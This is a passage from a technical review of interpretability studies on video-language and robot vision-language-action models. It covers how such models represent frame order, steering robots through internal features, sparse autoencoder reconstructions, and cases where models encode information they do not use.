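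When the researchers tested VideoLLaMA3 on longer videos, using 8 and 24 frames, they found similar layer ranges, but blocking had less effect. They suggest that many frames were irrelevant and that the more detailed questions gave the model other clues. Even 24 frames are few for a long recording, and the largest model they studied had 13 billion parameters.

### Order from causal attention

*Causality Matters* (Shi, Long and colleagues, 2025) argues that the model gets the order of frames mainly from the causal mask rather than from the position codes that mark each visual token's place in the sequence.

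A causal mask, which stops each frame from attending to later ones, could let a model tell the order of frames without position codes. In a simplified example, a video has two frames, A with a closed drawer and B with an open one, and each frame gives equal weight to itself and any earlier frame. If A comes first, attention outputs A at the first frame and (A + B)/2 at the second. If B comes first, it outputs B and then (A + B)/2. Later layers can use this difference to tell the two orders apart. Without the mask, attention outputs (A + B)/2 at both frames whichever comes first, and the order is lost.

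Shi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on TempCompass, a set of questions about short videos. When they reversed the position codes of the frames, the probability of the correct answer fell by only 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points. When they reversed the frames but kept each frame's original code, it fell by up to 15.45 points. Shuffling the question's position codes in the first layer lowered it by as much as 53 points, so the model relies on position codes mostly for text.

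The causal mask also makes the last frame a natural place for information to collect, because only that frame can attend to all the others. When Shi and colleagues let the question attend only to the first frame, the correct answer's probability fell by more than 8 points on multiple-choice questions. It typically fell by less than 2 points when the question could attend only to the last frame. But the last frame doesn't hold all the useful information, since restricting the question to it throughout layers 10 to 20 lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 66.5% to 64.1%. Discarding every visual token from layer 20 of 28 onward left accuracy at 66.6%, which fits the finding that the video affects the answer mainly before the later layers.

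These models received only eight sampled frames from each video. Qwen2.5-VL merges frames in pairs, so "the last frame" was two merged frames, a quarter of the visual input.

### A model that reads order from position codes

The causal account does not hold for every model. Molmo2 lets visual tokens attend in both directions, so the mask can't give it the order of frames. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (Rahman, 2026) compares Molmo2 with Qwen3-VL, which uses causal attention throughout.

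Rahman played clips in reverse under two conditions. In one, the position codes followed the new order, as they would for any video. In the other, each frame kept its original code, so the codes contradicted the order in which the frames were shown. Rahman counted how often a model reported the reversed movement and how often it reported the original movement. Guessing would produce each answer 25% of the time.

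| Model | Codes follow the new order: reversed movement | Frames keep original codes: reversed movement | Frames keep original codes: original movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 63% | 61% | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79% | 65% | 5% |
| Molmo2-4B | 65% | 5% | 62% |
| Molmo2-8B | 60% | 8% | 67% |

Changing only the position codes reversed Molmo2's answers, while Qwen3-VL mostly followed the sequence. Scores alone don't show this difference, because both models gained about 20 points on TempCompass when given the full video instead of one frame.

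Factors other than the attention mask also have an influence. PerceptionLM uses causal attention but also tended to follow its position codes, though less than Molmo2 did. Like Molmo2, it has a single running index, whereas Qwen3-VL has separate indices for time, height and width. The three model families also differ in training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

A causal mask makes the order of frames available to a model, but doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to use it. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that shuffling the frames hardly changed how well vision-language models recognised emotions, although it lowered the scores of specialised video models by 15–16%.

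### Temporal IDs

In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that the model marks where or when an object appears by adding a vector to the word for that object in the text. They call these vectors spatial and temporal IDs.

To find a temporal ID, the researchers placed the same object in different frames of artificial eight-frame videos and recorded the activation at its word in the question. They subtracted the object's average over all frames, which removes what the activation says about the object itself, and then averaged over objects:

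ID(f) = average over o of [x(o, f) − x̄(o)]

Here x(o, f) is the activation at the word for object o when it appears in frame f, and x̄(o) is the object's average.

An invented example, in which each activation has two numbers, shows how a swap works. A dog appears in frame 2 of eight and a cat in frame 5, and the question is whether the dog comes before or after the cat. The second number in both averages is 1, and ID(f) = (0, 0.8 × (f − 4.5)).

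| Word | Average | In the original video | In the reversed video |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (3, 1) | frame 2: (3, −1) | frame 7: (3, 3) |
| cat | (−3, 1) | frame 5: (−3, 1.4) | frame 4: (−3, 0.6) |

If later layers compare the second numbers, the model answers "before" for the original video, because −1 is less than 1.4. The researcher runs the model on the original video again but replaces the activations at "dog" and "cat" with those from the reversed video. The second numbers become 3 and 0.6, and the answer changes to "after", even though the visual tokens still come from the original video.

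Steering should have the same effect without a second video. Adding ID(7) and subtracting ID(2) changes the dog's activation from (3, −1) to (3, 3), as the swap did. The first number, which identifies the dog, stays the same.

In LLaVA-Video, swapping the object words between a video and its reversed version affected answers mainly when done in the middle layers, though the results were noisy. Steering towards later temporal IDs made the model favour "after", while earlier ones made it favour "before". Kang and colleagues also extracted temporal IDs from VideoLLaMA3 and Qwen2.5-VL.

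The evidence is stronger for space than for time. Across 11 models, steering with spatial IDs reversed about 64% of answers about left and right, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same size. The paper reports no such rate for time. Each added vector was scaled to five times the length of the activation it changed, and the 29.5% shows how often an intervention that large can reverse answers even when its direction is random.

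Spatial IDs also helped with diagnosing errors and training models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, steering an object up or down also changed answers about whether it was in front or behind, so the model seems to confuse height with depth. When Kang and colleagues trained a small model to produce accurate spatial IDs, it reached 91% accuracy on photographs, compared with 85% after the same amount of ordinary training.

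### Do the two accounts conflict?

Causal attention and temporal IDs mostly describe different stages, so a model could use both. Causal attention is a way for order to arise among the visual tokens, and a word might later store that order as a temporal ID. Salazar and colleagues' finding that spatial relations pass through the text positions also fits the idea that words carry this kind of information.

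The evidence conflicts on where the IDs come from. Kang and colleagues' simplified derivation treats a spatial ID as a transformed position code that attention has copied to the object's word. If temporal IDs arose the same way, reversing the position codes should disrupt answers about time, but Shi and colleagues found that this had little effect in Qwen2.5-VL. Kang and colleagues also note that temporal IDs appear in models without special time codes, which suggests that the derivation is incomplete.

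Rahman's intervention could show where any given model's temporal IDs come from. A researcher would reverse the frames but keep their original position codes, then extract the IDs. If an object's ID matched its code, the ID would come from the codes, but if it matched the object's place in the reversed sequence, causal attention would be the likelier source. Given Rahman's results, Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL would probably differ.

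### Do events appear later than objects?

Kim and colleagues also report that visual tokens represent objects in very early layers and events only from the middle layers onward. The evidence for this comes from the logit lens and is weaker than the knockout results.

The researchers applied the lens to a 13-billion-parameter model on one task, which was to say which action came first. At each layer, they took the top word for every visual token and counted how many of these words matched two lists of words from the questions. The 19 "spatial" words are nearly all names of things, such as "cup", "laptop" and "door". The 13 "temporal" words are verbs and particles, including "sit", "hold", "eat", "on" and "up".

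These lists don't separate spatial words from temporal ones. A single photograph can show someone sitting or holding a cup, and "on" often describes a position. The result could mean that verbs appear later than nouns in this lens, whether or not the verbs depend on several frames.

Another problem is that, in still images, the logit lens misses content in the early layers that other lenses find. In one randomly sampled example from Krojer and colleagues, the logit lens decoded a visual token at the input as "cir", "faucet" and "rawn", while LatentLens matched the same token to phrases about paws and tails. This bias can't by itself explain the whole pattern, since the logit lens did find object words early in the video model. The lens would also have to miss verbs more often than nouns, and we can't tell from the published counts whether it does.

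Some delay is nevertheless certain in this model because CLIP processes each frame separately. No visual token can represent a change between frames until attention has combined information from those frames. According to the knockout results, this happens mainly in layers 6 to 15. It is unclear whether the word counts measure the same process.

Evidence from probes is mixed. In Qwen3-VL-4B, Rahman found that a linear probe's score for the order of frames rose from 0.27 at the start of layer 3 to 0.84 by layer 20. This supports late emergence without relying on the logit lens. But the score didn't rise when Rahman reversed the position codes, even though the model's answers mostly follow the visual sequence. The probe may therefore be detecting something the model largely doesn't need.

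Sethuraman and colleagues found the opposite trend for playback direction in Qwen2.5-VL. Their probes could read it after the encoder and connector, but it became harder to read in later layers of the language model. The early probes received all the frames in order, whereas those in the language model received only the last visual token. Scores can therefore be compared between layers of the language model, but not with those of the early probes.

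Repeating the word analysis with LatentLens and the Jacobian lens would show how much of the delay comes from the logit lens. The analysis could usefully compare words for objects, for actions visible in one frame, such as "sit", and for changes that take at least two frames to see, such as "stand up". LatentLens would need new reference phrases, because its existing captions describe still photographs. A video made of one repeated frame would be a useful control, because any word that the lens still returned for it would not be evidence about time.

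If all three groups of words appeared in the first layers, either the reported delay would be an artefact of the original lens or the new lens would be responding to single frames. The control could help detect the second problem. If only the words for change appeared late, the results would support a narrower version of the claim. If "sit" also appeared late, the delay would apply to actions in general, not to time.

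### Strengthening temporal evidence

If a model contains temporal evidence that it fails to use, strengthening that evidence should improve its answers. Lin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SPOD*, tried this without retraining the models. Their method averages the activations for each frame at a late layer and computes weighted differences between neighbouring frames:

δᵢ = wᵢ(Hᵢ − Hᵢ₋₁)

Here Hᵢ is the average for frame i, and the weight wᵢ is larger for frames that stand out from the rest or attract attention from the text. The method finds the four directions that best describe these differences. It also takes four directions from the text tokens, at right angles to the first four, which the researchers interpret as mainly static content and prior expectations. It then splits each final activation into three parts and rescales them:

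h′ = 1.2 h_change + 0.5 h_prior + h_rest

On VidHalluc, a test of whether models invent or misorder events, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall score rose from 64.2 to 73.5, and its scene-ordering score rose from 59.2 to 68.2. Two other models improved by 8.1 and 12.8 points overall. The method also helped a 72-billion-parameter model, much larger than those in the other studies here, although its scene-ordering score rose only from 84.0 to 85.7.

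These gains show that reading a model's activations can be useful, but they are weaker evidence that the model had suppressed its knowledge of time. Strengthening the change directions alone raised the scene-ordering score by 2.5 points, and weakening the prior directions alone raised it by 0.6. Doing both raised it by 9.1, and it is unclear why the combination worked so much better. The published comparison does not include a test with random directions, which would show whether any similar rescaling helps. Qwen2.5-VL also improved from 47.4 to 54.3 on a general test of learning from educational videos, so the effect may not be specific to time.

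The change directions also don't distinguish forwards from backwards. If the frame averages stayed the same, reversing a video would turn each difference Hᵢ − Hᵢ₋₁ into its negative, which lies along the same line. The method can therefore strengthen evidence that something changed, but it doesn't select evidence about which way it changed.

Shin, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Before It Fades*, used a difference that does depend on direction. They ran a model on a video and on its reversed copy, then subtracted the activations at the last position:

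τ = h_forward − h_reversed

The size of τ relative to the activation peaked in the middle-to-late layers of three models and then fell. The peak was much smaller for questions that did not concern time, such as whether a week has seven days. The researchers took τ at its peak and added it to the later layers, which raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on TempCompass from 73.4% to 75.6%. They also tried subtracting it.

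| Type of question | Original accuracy | τ added | τ subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in an object's attribute | 77.2% | +6.6 points | −36.3 |
| Order of events | 75.8% | +3.9 | −27.4 |
| Direction | 59.1% | +2.3 | −12.6 |
| Speed | 59.2% | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| Action | 94.9% | −1.7 | −0.4 |

Subtracting τ seriously harmed performance only on questions whose answers can change when the video is played backwards. This result is more specific than SPOD's, and is good evidence that τ carries information about order that can affect the answer.

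It is less clear that the model had been losing this information. Adding τ helped far less than subtracting it hurt, which would make sense if the model already used most of what τ contains. The shrinking of τ in later layers may also be harmless, because those layers turn the result into a word and no longer need the evidence for it.

Adding τ also did not improve answers to some of the simplest questions about time, such as whether a clip is running forwards or backwards. On two sets of clips that test this, all three models scored 50.0% on one and 51.6% on the other, both before and after the change. The Qwen2.5-VL result agrees with Han and colleagues' finding that the model stayed near chance on such questions.

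## Models that see, read and act

The models discussed so far produce text answers, so a researcher can compare an internal feature with the answer it affects. A vision-language-action model outputs movements, and each movement changes the images the model receives next.

### From camera images to movements

At each step, the model receives images from one or more cameras, an instruction such as "put the soup in the basket", and readings of the robot's position, such as its joint angles and how far its gripper is open. The language model receives the instruction and the position readings along with the visual tokens, although some models pass the readings straight to the part that generates actions.

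A typical action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, produces these numbers much as a language model produces words. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenVLA divides each number's range into 256 bins and outputs one token per number. π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, instead has a second, smaller network called the action expert, which draws on the language model's activations through attention and produces 50 actions at once as continuous numbers.

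The action expert learns by flow matching, which Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, describe as follows. Training mixes a demonstrated sequence of actions x₁ with random noise x₀:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

The network receives the mixture and learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀, which leads from the noise to the actions. To generate actions, it starts from noise and follows its predicted velocity in small steps. For example, if one number starts at 0.8 and the right value is 0.3, the velocity is −0.5, and ten steps of −0.05 reach the target.

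The robot carries out some or all of these actions, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats. Researchers call one complete attempt at a task a rollout.

Jin and colleagues give two reasons why features are harder to name in these models. A lens works by translating into a vocabulary, and there is no vocabulary for movements. It is also hard to tell from a single action whether a change matters. Moving the gripper two millimetres to the left may be harmless, or it may make the robot miss a handle and leave it facing a scene that never appeared in training. Researchers therefore have to run whole tasks many times, which is slow and expensive.

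### Steering with words for speed and height

Most robot models begin as vision-language models, so they may still contain directions that correspond to words. In September 2025, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for such directions in the MLPs, the small networks that process each position separately. An MLP's output is a weighted sum:

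MLP(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(x) wᵢ

Each wᵢ is a fixed vector, called a value vector, and its weight aᵢ(x) depends on the input. The researchers scored every word in the output vocabulary against each value vector, as the logit lens does with activations, and used the top-scoring words as the vector's label. The top-scoring words for one vector in the robot model π0 included "tough", "strength" and "strong".

To check how common such vectors were, they sampled ten vectors from each layer and looked for a pattern shared by at least four of each vector's top 30 tokens. They found patterns about as often in π0 as in the vision-language model it was built from, even though π0 had since learned to output only action tokens.

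Häon and colleagues steered models by choosing a group of value vectors with related labels and setting their weights to a fixed number, whatever the input. They first tested this with OpenVLA on ten long tasks in LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks. The gripper moved 27.73% further on average when they fixed the weights of groups labelled "fast" than when they fixed those of groups labelled "slow". The size of the effect varied greatly between settings, and in at least one the effect was slightly reversed.

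The next tests used a UR5 robot arm and a version of π0 that outputs action tokens. The researchers fine-tuned the model on demonstrations in which the arm lifted a toy penguin to different heights, with instructions that didn't mention height. Over ten rollouts per condition, steering with six "low" vectors produced the lowest lifts. Random vectors had little effect, so the choice of vectors mattered, but the "high" vectors also had little effect.

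The speed test was less direct because the researchers only computed what each steered version would do, while the robot carried out the unsteered actions. The "slow" vectors reduced the size of the predicted movements, but the test doesn't show whether the robot could complete the task while steered to move slowly.

The labels were also broader than they sound. To find vectors for "slow", Häon and colleagues searched for both "slow" and "safe", and the top words for three of the six vectors they used were mainly forms of "safe". So the effect could be due to caution as much as speed. They acknowledge that a group of vectors can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

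Jin and colleagues tried the same method on another robot arm, controlled by π0.5, with directions for "red" and "yellow". The steered arm did not consistently approach the matching colour, and the results overlapped with those from steering with random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better, whereas Häon and colleagues found steering more effective than adding words such as "low" to the instruction. Directions that scale a movement may be easier to find than directions that choose its target, but the two studies also used different models.

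### Replaying one task during another

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang), first released in March 2026, covers five vision-language-action models and more than 420,000 rollouts. The researchers recorded a model's activations during one task and copied them, step by step, into the same model while it performed another. This replaced nearly all the activations at the end of the action expert, rather than changing a few directions.

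In π0.5, researchers replaced the activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at all 50 action positions, with activations recorded during another task. The robot's movements followed the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 rollouts. Random vectors of the same size made the movements resemble the recorded task no more often than chance. On a real UR10e arm, the copied activations produced the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials for one pair of tasks and 18 of 26 with the tasks swapped. When the researchers moved the target object 10–15 cm before copying the activations, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials.

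Grant and colleagues conclude that the model represents a movement to fixed coordinates, not a concept such as "pick up the cup", but their method would produce this result either way. Once they replace the last layers' activations, the output no longer depends on what the cameras show. In their check, a run that also reused the recorded noise reproduced the recorded action exactly. The arm would go to the old position even if earlier layers had located the cup by sight. When the researchers gave π0.5 the matching instruction without copying activations, it reached the moved object.

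Behavioural tests give better evidence that these models depend on familiar positions. In LIBERO-PRO, a test cited by Grant and colleagues, small changes to object positions lowered π0.5's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%.

For other models, the result depends on whether the researchers count steps that resemble both tasks about equally. In X-VLA, a model with about one billion parameters, the movements followed the recorded task 99.8% of the time when those steps were excluded and 39.5% when they were included.

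### When a good reconstruction makes the robot fail

A researcher training a sparse autoencoder on an action expert can process each of the expert's many action positions separately. The researcher can also average the activations across positions into one vector, reconstruct that vector, and copy the result back to every position.

Averaging activations across positions can remove the order of a movement. Suppose one number in the activations controls the gripper, with 1 for open and −1 for closed, and its values at four positions are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The average is 0. Even an autoencoder that reconstructs this average perfectly returns 0 at every position, which loses the instruction to open and then close.

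Grant and colleagues replaced a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions and ran the tasks. In π0.5, the reconstructions explained more than 95% of the variance, but the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The high score probably reflects how well the autoencoder rebuilt the average across positions, not the activations at each position.

| Model | Normal success | Positions reconstructed separately | Positions averaged |
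|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

Other researchers have cited this as a general rule, but in the current version of the study, averaging is disastrous for only two of the five models. In X-VLA, averaging works better than reconstructing each position separately.

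How researchers put the result back into the model also matters. They can keep the original activations and add only their change to the autoencoder's features. In single tests, this raised success with averaging from 0% to 73.3% in OpenVLA-OFT and from 2.0% to 82.0% in GR00T N1.5. There is no such test for π0.5. But the original activations still contain the details of each position, so the higher success rates don't show that the averaged features preserve them.

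A reconstruction can fail without any averaging. Jin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on layer 16 of OpenVLA that explained 99.9% of the variance, but the model failed every task when it used the reconstructions, compared with a normal success rate of 68.0%. Small errors can move an action into a neighbouring bin, and each of the seven action tokens depends on the ones before it. The failed rollouts usually ended with the robot almost still, so the model kept receiving nearly the same images and never recovered. In π0.5, reconstructions at every tested layer kept success above 95%.

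Grant and colleagues also tried the training term that Bhalla and colleagues developed to keep features steady over time. It made features at neighbouring time steps almost identical, typically raising their similarity from about 0.86 to 0.997. All five models completed tasks less often than with an ordinary autoencoder that processed each position separately. Features that barely change can't mark the moment when an approach becomes a grasp. The researchers tested the term only at its default strength, so a weaker version might reduce task success less.

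### Labelling features by events

In a May 2026 study, Jin and colleagues link features to what the robot was doing instead of to words. They first reduce the gripper's path to a few points, chosen so that straight lines between them stay close to the original path. These points often mark events such as a grasp or a release. They then group similar points from different rollouts of a task, using the images, the robot's position and task progress.

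Next, it scores how well each feature's activation matches a pattern of change around the event:

score = max(0, Σ_δ q(δ) z(t + δ))

Here z is the feature's activation, t is the time of the event, and δ runs over five steps on either side. The pattern q is a brief spike, a step up or a step down. Its values add up to zero, so a feature whose activation is constant scores zero. A feature that switches on when the gripper closes scores high with the step-up pattern.

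To test the scores, the researchers silenced one high-scoring feature at a time in OpenVLA's last layer. The success rate fell from 68.0% to an average of 48.8%. Silencing features chosen for high activation lowered it only to about 64%, and silencing random features didn't lower it. In this model, timing was a better guide to a feature's importance than overall activity.

The results for π0.5 were less specific. Silencing single features in its vision-language part changed the success rate by less than three percentage points. In the action expert, silencing any one of the top features reduced the success rate to between 0% and 15.2% on average, whether the researchers chose the features by timing or by activity. In both OpenVLA and the action expert, silencing features chosen for one task also harmed another task about as much. A label such as "grasping the cup" would therefore be too narrow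 for many of these features.

Success rates can miss changes in how a robot moves. Jin and colleagues picked a feature in the action expert at random, as a control, and strengthened it by half. The robot then lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average and still completed all 30 trials. A second feature, selected by its score, raised the bowl by 7.2 cm in another task, and the robot succeeded in all 20 trials. Researchers can evidently find a feature that is useful for steering a robot without understanding what the feature represents.

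### Features with several dimensions

A standard sparse autoencoder describes each feature with one direction and one strength. That is a poor fit for something like the gripper's position, which varies in three dimensions, so the autoencoder may divide it among many features. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), released in October, gives each feature a small block of directions instead:

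x̂ = Σ_g z_g D_g

For a three-dimensional block, z_g is a list of three numbers and D_g contains three directions. As in the TopK design, only the strongest blocks stay active. The length of z_g shows how strongly the feature is present, and its direction shows which variation of the feature it is. For example, (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0) have the same strength but could represent two different gripper positions.

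The researchers also tested steering on MolmoAct2, another robot model. They told it to put one object in a basket, then changed features at that object's name to make it choose a second object. Across 60 trials with three pairs of objects, the robot placed the second object in the basket 93.3% of the time with blocks and 75.0% with an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The edits used about 2.3 blocks or 2.5 ordinary features, but each block contains three numbers, so the block edits weren't smaller.

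But ordinary features did better than standard blocks in another test. The researchers changed the visual tokens and compared the predicted movement with the result of replacing the full activations. On new episodes, ordinary features reproduced 97.3% of that effect and standard blocks 84.6%.

The same study used a feature in π0.5 that became active after failed grasps. The researchers found the training clips in which it was active and retrained the model so that it did not learn from the actions in them, about 1.4% of the training tokens. They then closed the gripper by hand just before a grasp and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. The retrained model took 12.93 seconds on average, compared with 3.13 seconds for the unmodified model and 4.34 seconds for a model retrained without a random selection of the same size. The text of the paper gives a different pair of averages, 14.25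 and 1.89 seconds, but both sets of figures show a long delay. The retrained model still completed all 20 ordinary trials.

### How much a change in movement proves

When steering changes a movement as predicted, the direction has some influence on the action, but its label can still be wrong or incomplete. For example, a direction labelled "slow" that makes a robot arm move less might represent caution, a heavy load or the end of a task. The intervention might also have damaged the model in a way that shrinks every action.

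If the direction represents the end of a task, steering with it should also make the robot release the object, while if it represents a heavy load, steering might change the robot's grip. Steering the opposite way and testing the direction on other tasks would provide further evidence.

Redirecting a robot to another object is more convincing because a damaged model is unlikely to grasp and place that object successfully. But each test involved only two objects. If the researchers steered the model from an apple to a banana, a direction that meant "not the apple" could have produced the same result as one that meant "banana". A third object on the table would help distinguish them.

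A different kind of test, which didn't depend on adding an unusual activation to the model, supports the failed-grasp feature. The researchers used the feature's label to predict which training data taught the robot to recover, and removing those data delayed recovery without harming performance on ordinary trials. The feature may still respond to things other than failed grasps.

### Do robots follow instructions?

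Robot models can complete a task without using the instruction if the scene already shows what to do. The LIBERO benchmark makes this easy to test. In its "goal" set, one scene allows several tasks, so the model needs the instruction to choose between them, while in its "object" set the scene is usually enough to identify the task.

Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with an empty one. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only from 100% to 96.0% on the object set, but from 98.0% to 12.0% on the goal set. π0.5's fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on the object set and from 92.6% to 5.8% on the goal set. SmolVLA, the smallest of the five models, failed all 500 attempts on the object set without an instruction. Models can therefore depend on an instruction even when the scene makes it unnecessary.

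A model can receive an instruction without following it. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials. Changing the name of the object in the instruction had no significant effect on where the gripper ended up.

Xie and Alanwar tested what models do when the instruction and the layout of the scene indicate different tasks. One model followed the instruction in 97% of trials when only the instruction identified the task, but in none when the two conflicted. A single model trained on both kinds of scene performed almost the same, at 98% and 0%. π0.5 followed the instruction in 28% of trials with the same conflicts and completed neither task in 42%. Xie and Alanwar suggest that a model may learn to ignore the instruction when the training scenes already show which task to do.

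These models still encode the instruction even when it has little effect on their behaviour. Grant and colleagues report that probes could identify the type of instruction with more than 99% accuracy.

The researchers also tested whether a single direction in π0.5's activations could take the place of an instruction. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, the model completed the intended task in 12 of 150 trials. Adding the direction at the filler's positions in an early layer raised this to 113, compared with 139 for the real instruction. A random direction gave 6, and a direction for another task gave 2. This is good evidence that the direction carries the goal when a scene allows several tasks. The researchers didn't test whether it could override a conflicting instruction.

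### Tracing the instruction through the action expert

In October 2026, Wulff and Cangelosi examined where the instruction affects the action-generating parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a robot model from NVIDIA. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and changed the instructions in five ways: they substituted synonyms, used more general words, reversed directions (such as "right" for "left"), named objects absent from the scene, or left the instruction empty. They then restored activations from the original instruction, one layer at a time, and measured the change in the flow-matching error.

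Because patching every layer is slow, they first estimated the effects from gradients:

estimated effect = (a_original − a_changed) · ∇M

Here M is the error and ∇M is its rate of change with respect to the activation. The estimate assumes that the error changes linearly between the two activations.

Both models reacted fairly weakly to synonyms and more general words, but strongly to empty instructions and reversed directions. In GR00T, naming an object that wasn't there had almost the same effect as using a synonym for the real one. A model should ignore synonyms but not a change of object. GR00T's weak response to the absent object is consistent with the finding that object names barely affected where π0.5 moved its gripper.

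In GR00T, the effects were concentrated in the early layers and rose and fell in step with its cross-attention layers, which bring in information from the vision-language part. In π0.5, they appeared in the earliest layers, around layer 6, and near the end.

The map for GR00T is more reliable than the one for π0.5. On selected layers, its estimates correlated at 0.946 with the results of actual patching, compared with only 0.089 for π0.5. In several π0.5 layers, the estimate for reversed directions was slightly above zero, but actual patching showed a strong negative effect. The gradient method therefore missed some of the places where direction words mattered most.

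Even the patching results don't show that either model understands "left" and "right". Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration. If the robot moved to the left plate in that demonstration and the instruction is changed to "right", the error rises whether the model correctly predicts a movement to the right plate or just predicts badly. Letting the robot act on the changed instruction, with both plates within reach, would show which is happening.

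## When a model's answers and its internal representations disagree

Robot models can encode an instruction that barely affects what they do, and visual question answering models show a similar gap. A model may answer wrongly even though its activations contain the information it needed. Conversely, it may answer correctly but would have given the same answer without the image. Both mismatches make test scores a poor guide to what information a model gets from an image.

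### Wrong answers despite the right information

When a model calls a red traffic light green, the correct colour may be missing from its visual tokens, or it may be present but unused. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, October 2026) estimated how often each happens. It tested LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with questions about the colour, material or shape of one object in a crowded photograph. Each question listed the possible answers, such as 11 colours.

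The researchers' method, VELens, builds on the logit lens. It ranks the whole vocabulary at each visual token inside the object's annotated box and computes

s = (wrong options ranked below the right one) / (all wrong options)

If seven of the ten other colours rank below "red", s is 0.7. VELens averages s over the object's tokens to get one number per layer, and a logistic regression converts these numbers into a yes or no. A second probe checks for evidence of the object itself. The best pair of probes reached an AUC of 0.95 on LLaVA and 0.91 on Qwen.

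Both probes found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since a probe can be wrong, Veikherman and colleagues also derived bounds. Let μ be the true share of errors in which the evidence is present, m the share in which the probes find nothing, and m_noise the same share after the researchers add noise to the object. The method assumes that the probes miss truly absent evidence at least as often as they miss evidence in the noisy images. The errors without evidence, a share of 1 − μ, must then produce at least m_noise(1 − μ) misses, so

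m ≥ m_noise(1 − μ), and therefore μ ≥ 1 − m / m_noise

For LLaVA, m is 15.6%, and the reported lower bound of 77.5% implies that m_noise was about 69%. Qwen's lower bound is 61.0%. The upper bound comes from blurring everything except the object, which raised LLaVA's detection rate only from 86.5% to 88.8%. The ratio of these rates gives an upper bound of about 97%, which rules out very little.

The 84.4% covers several kinds of error. VELens uses the object's annotated box, whereas the model receives only the object's name and has to find the object itself. If the model answers about a neighbouring object, the error still counts as a failure to use encoded information. Veikherman and colleagues intend this, since they describe the problem as locating, routing and using evidence.

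Some errors may also be disagreements about labels. To get a short list of options, the researchers converted "off white" to grey, "beige" to white and "octagonal" to triangular. A model that calls an off-white wall white is therefore marked wrong. If the probe has learned from the labels to classify off-white as grey, this case is counted as unused information, although nothing went wrong inside the model.

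Word associations are another possible problem. A visual token for a banana may rank "yellow" highly because the language model associates the two words, even if the token doesn't record the colour. Noise hides the banana along with its colour, so the lower bound doesn't rule out this explanation.

An intervention gives better evidence that the probes detect something relevant. The researchers strengthened attention from the text to the object's visual tokens in every layer, multiplying their weight relative to the other tokens by about 7.4. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others, but it also made about 5% of the previously correct answers wrong. The probe results help predict which errors extra attention can fix, but about three-quarters of the errors in which the probes had found evidence remained.

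### Probes compared with answers in other models

Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, introduced VLM-Lens, a toolkit that extracts activations from any layer of 16 vision-language models and more than 30 of their variants. Earlier toolkits for vision-language models each supported only one model. VLM-Lens collects activations for probing, but users have to add their own code to study attention or circuits.

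Sheta and colleagues probed eight models on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple coloured shapes. They averaged the activations over all input tokens in the middle or last layer and trained a two-layer network to answer the question from that average. The probes were almost perfect in many categories for Qwen2-VL-7B and MiniCPM-o. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, they did only slightly better than probes trained on shuffled labels.

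The researchers take the small difference as a sign of weaker competence in LLaVA. It could also result from averaging over all tokens, which may preserve every colour in the scene but not which object has which. One question, for example, asks for the colour of a small cylinder made of the same material as a big brown object. The study also reports the probes' accuracy without matching it to each model's own answers, so it doesn't measure how often a model fails to use what it encodes.

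A second demonstration used pictures of colour words, such as "white" written in yellow on a blue background. The researchers asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to describe the colour in one word. Its activations resembled reference pictures for all three colours, most strongly for the background colour. A one-word answer can name only one colour, so even a model that works perfectly would leave some of this information unused, which is a fault only when the question calls for that information.

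*RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* allows a closer comparison between probes and answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B in four simulated environments by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, and also tested it on still images from each. In FrozenLake, the model crosses a grid while avoiding holes. Before training, it counted the holes correctly 28.89% of the time, while a probe in the middle of the language model reached 80.56% accuracy. In EzPoints, a card game, probes on the encoder read the card values with 98–100% accuracy, but before training, the model named them correctly only 82.22% of the time.

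Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on still images by up to about 11 points. In FrozenLake, the accuracy of probes at the encoder stayed between 66% and 69%, while that of probes in the middle of the language model peaked at 93.33%. Attention to the average visual token rose slightly, from 0.340 to 0.358 times the attention to the average token overall.

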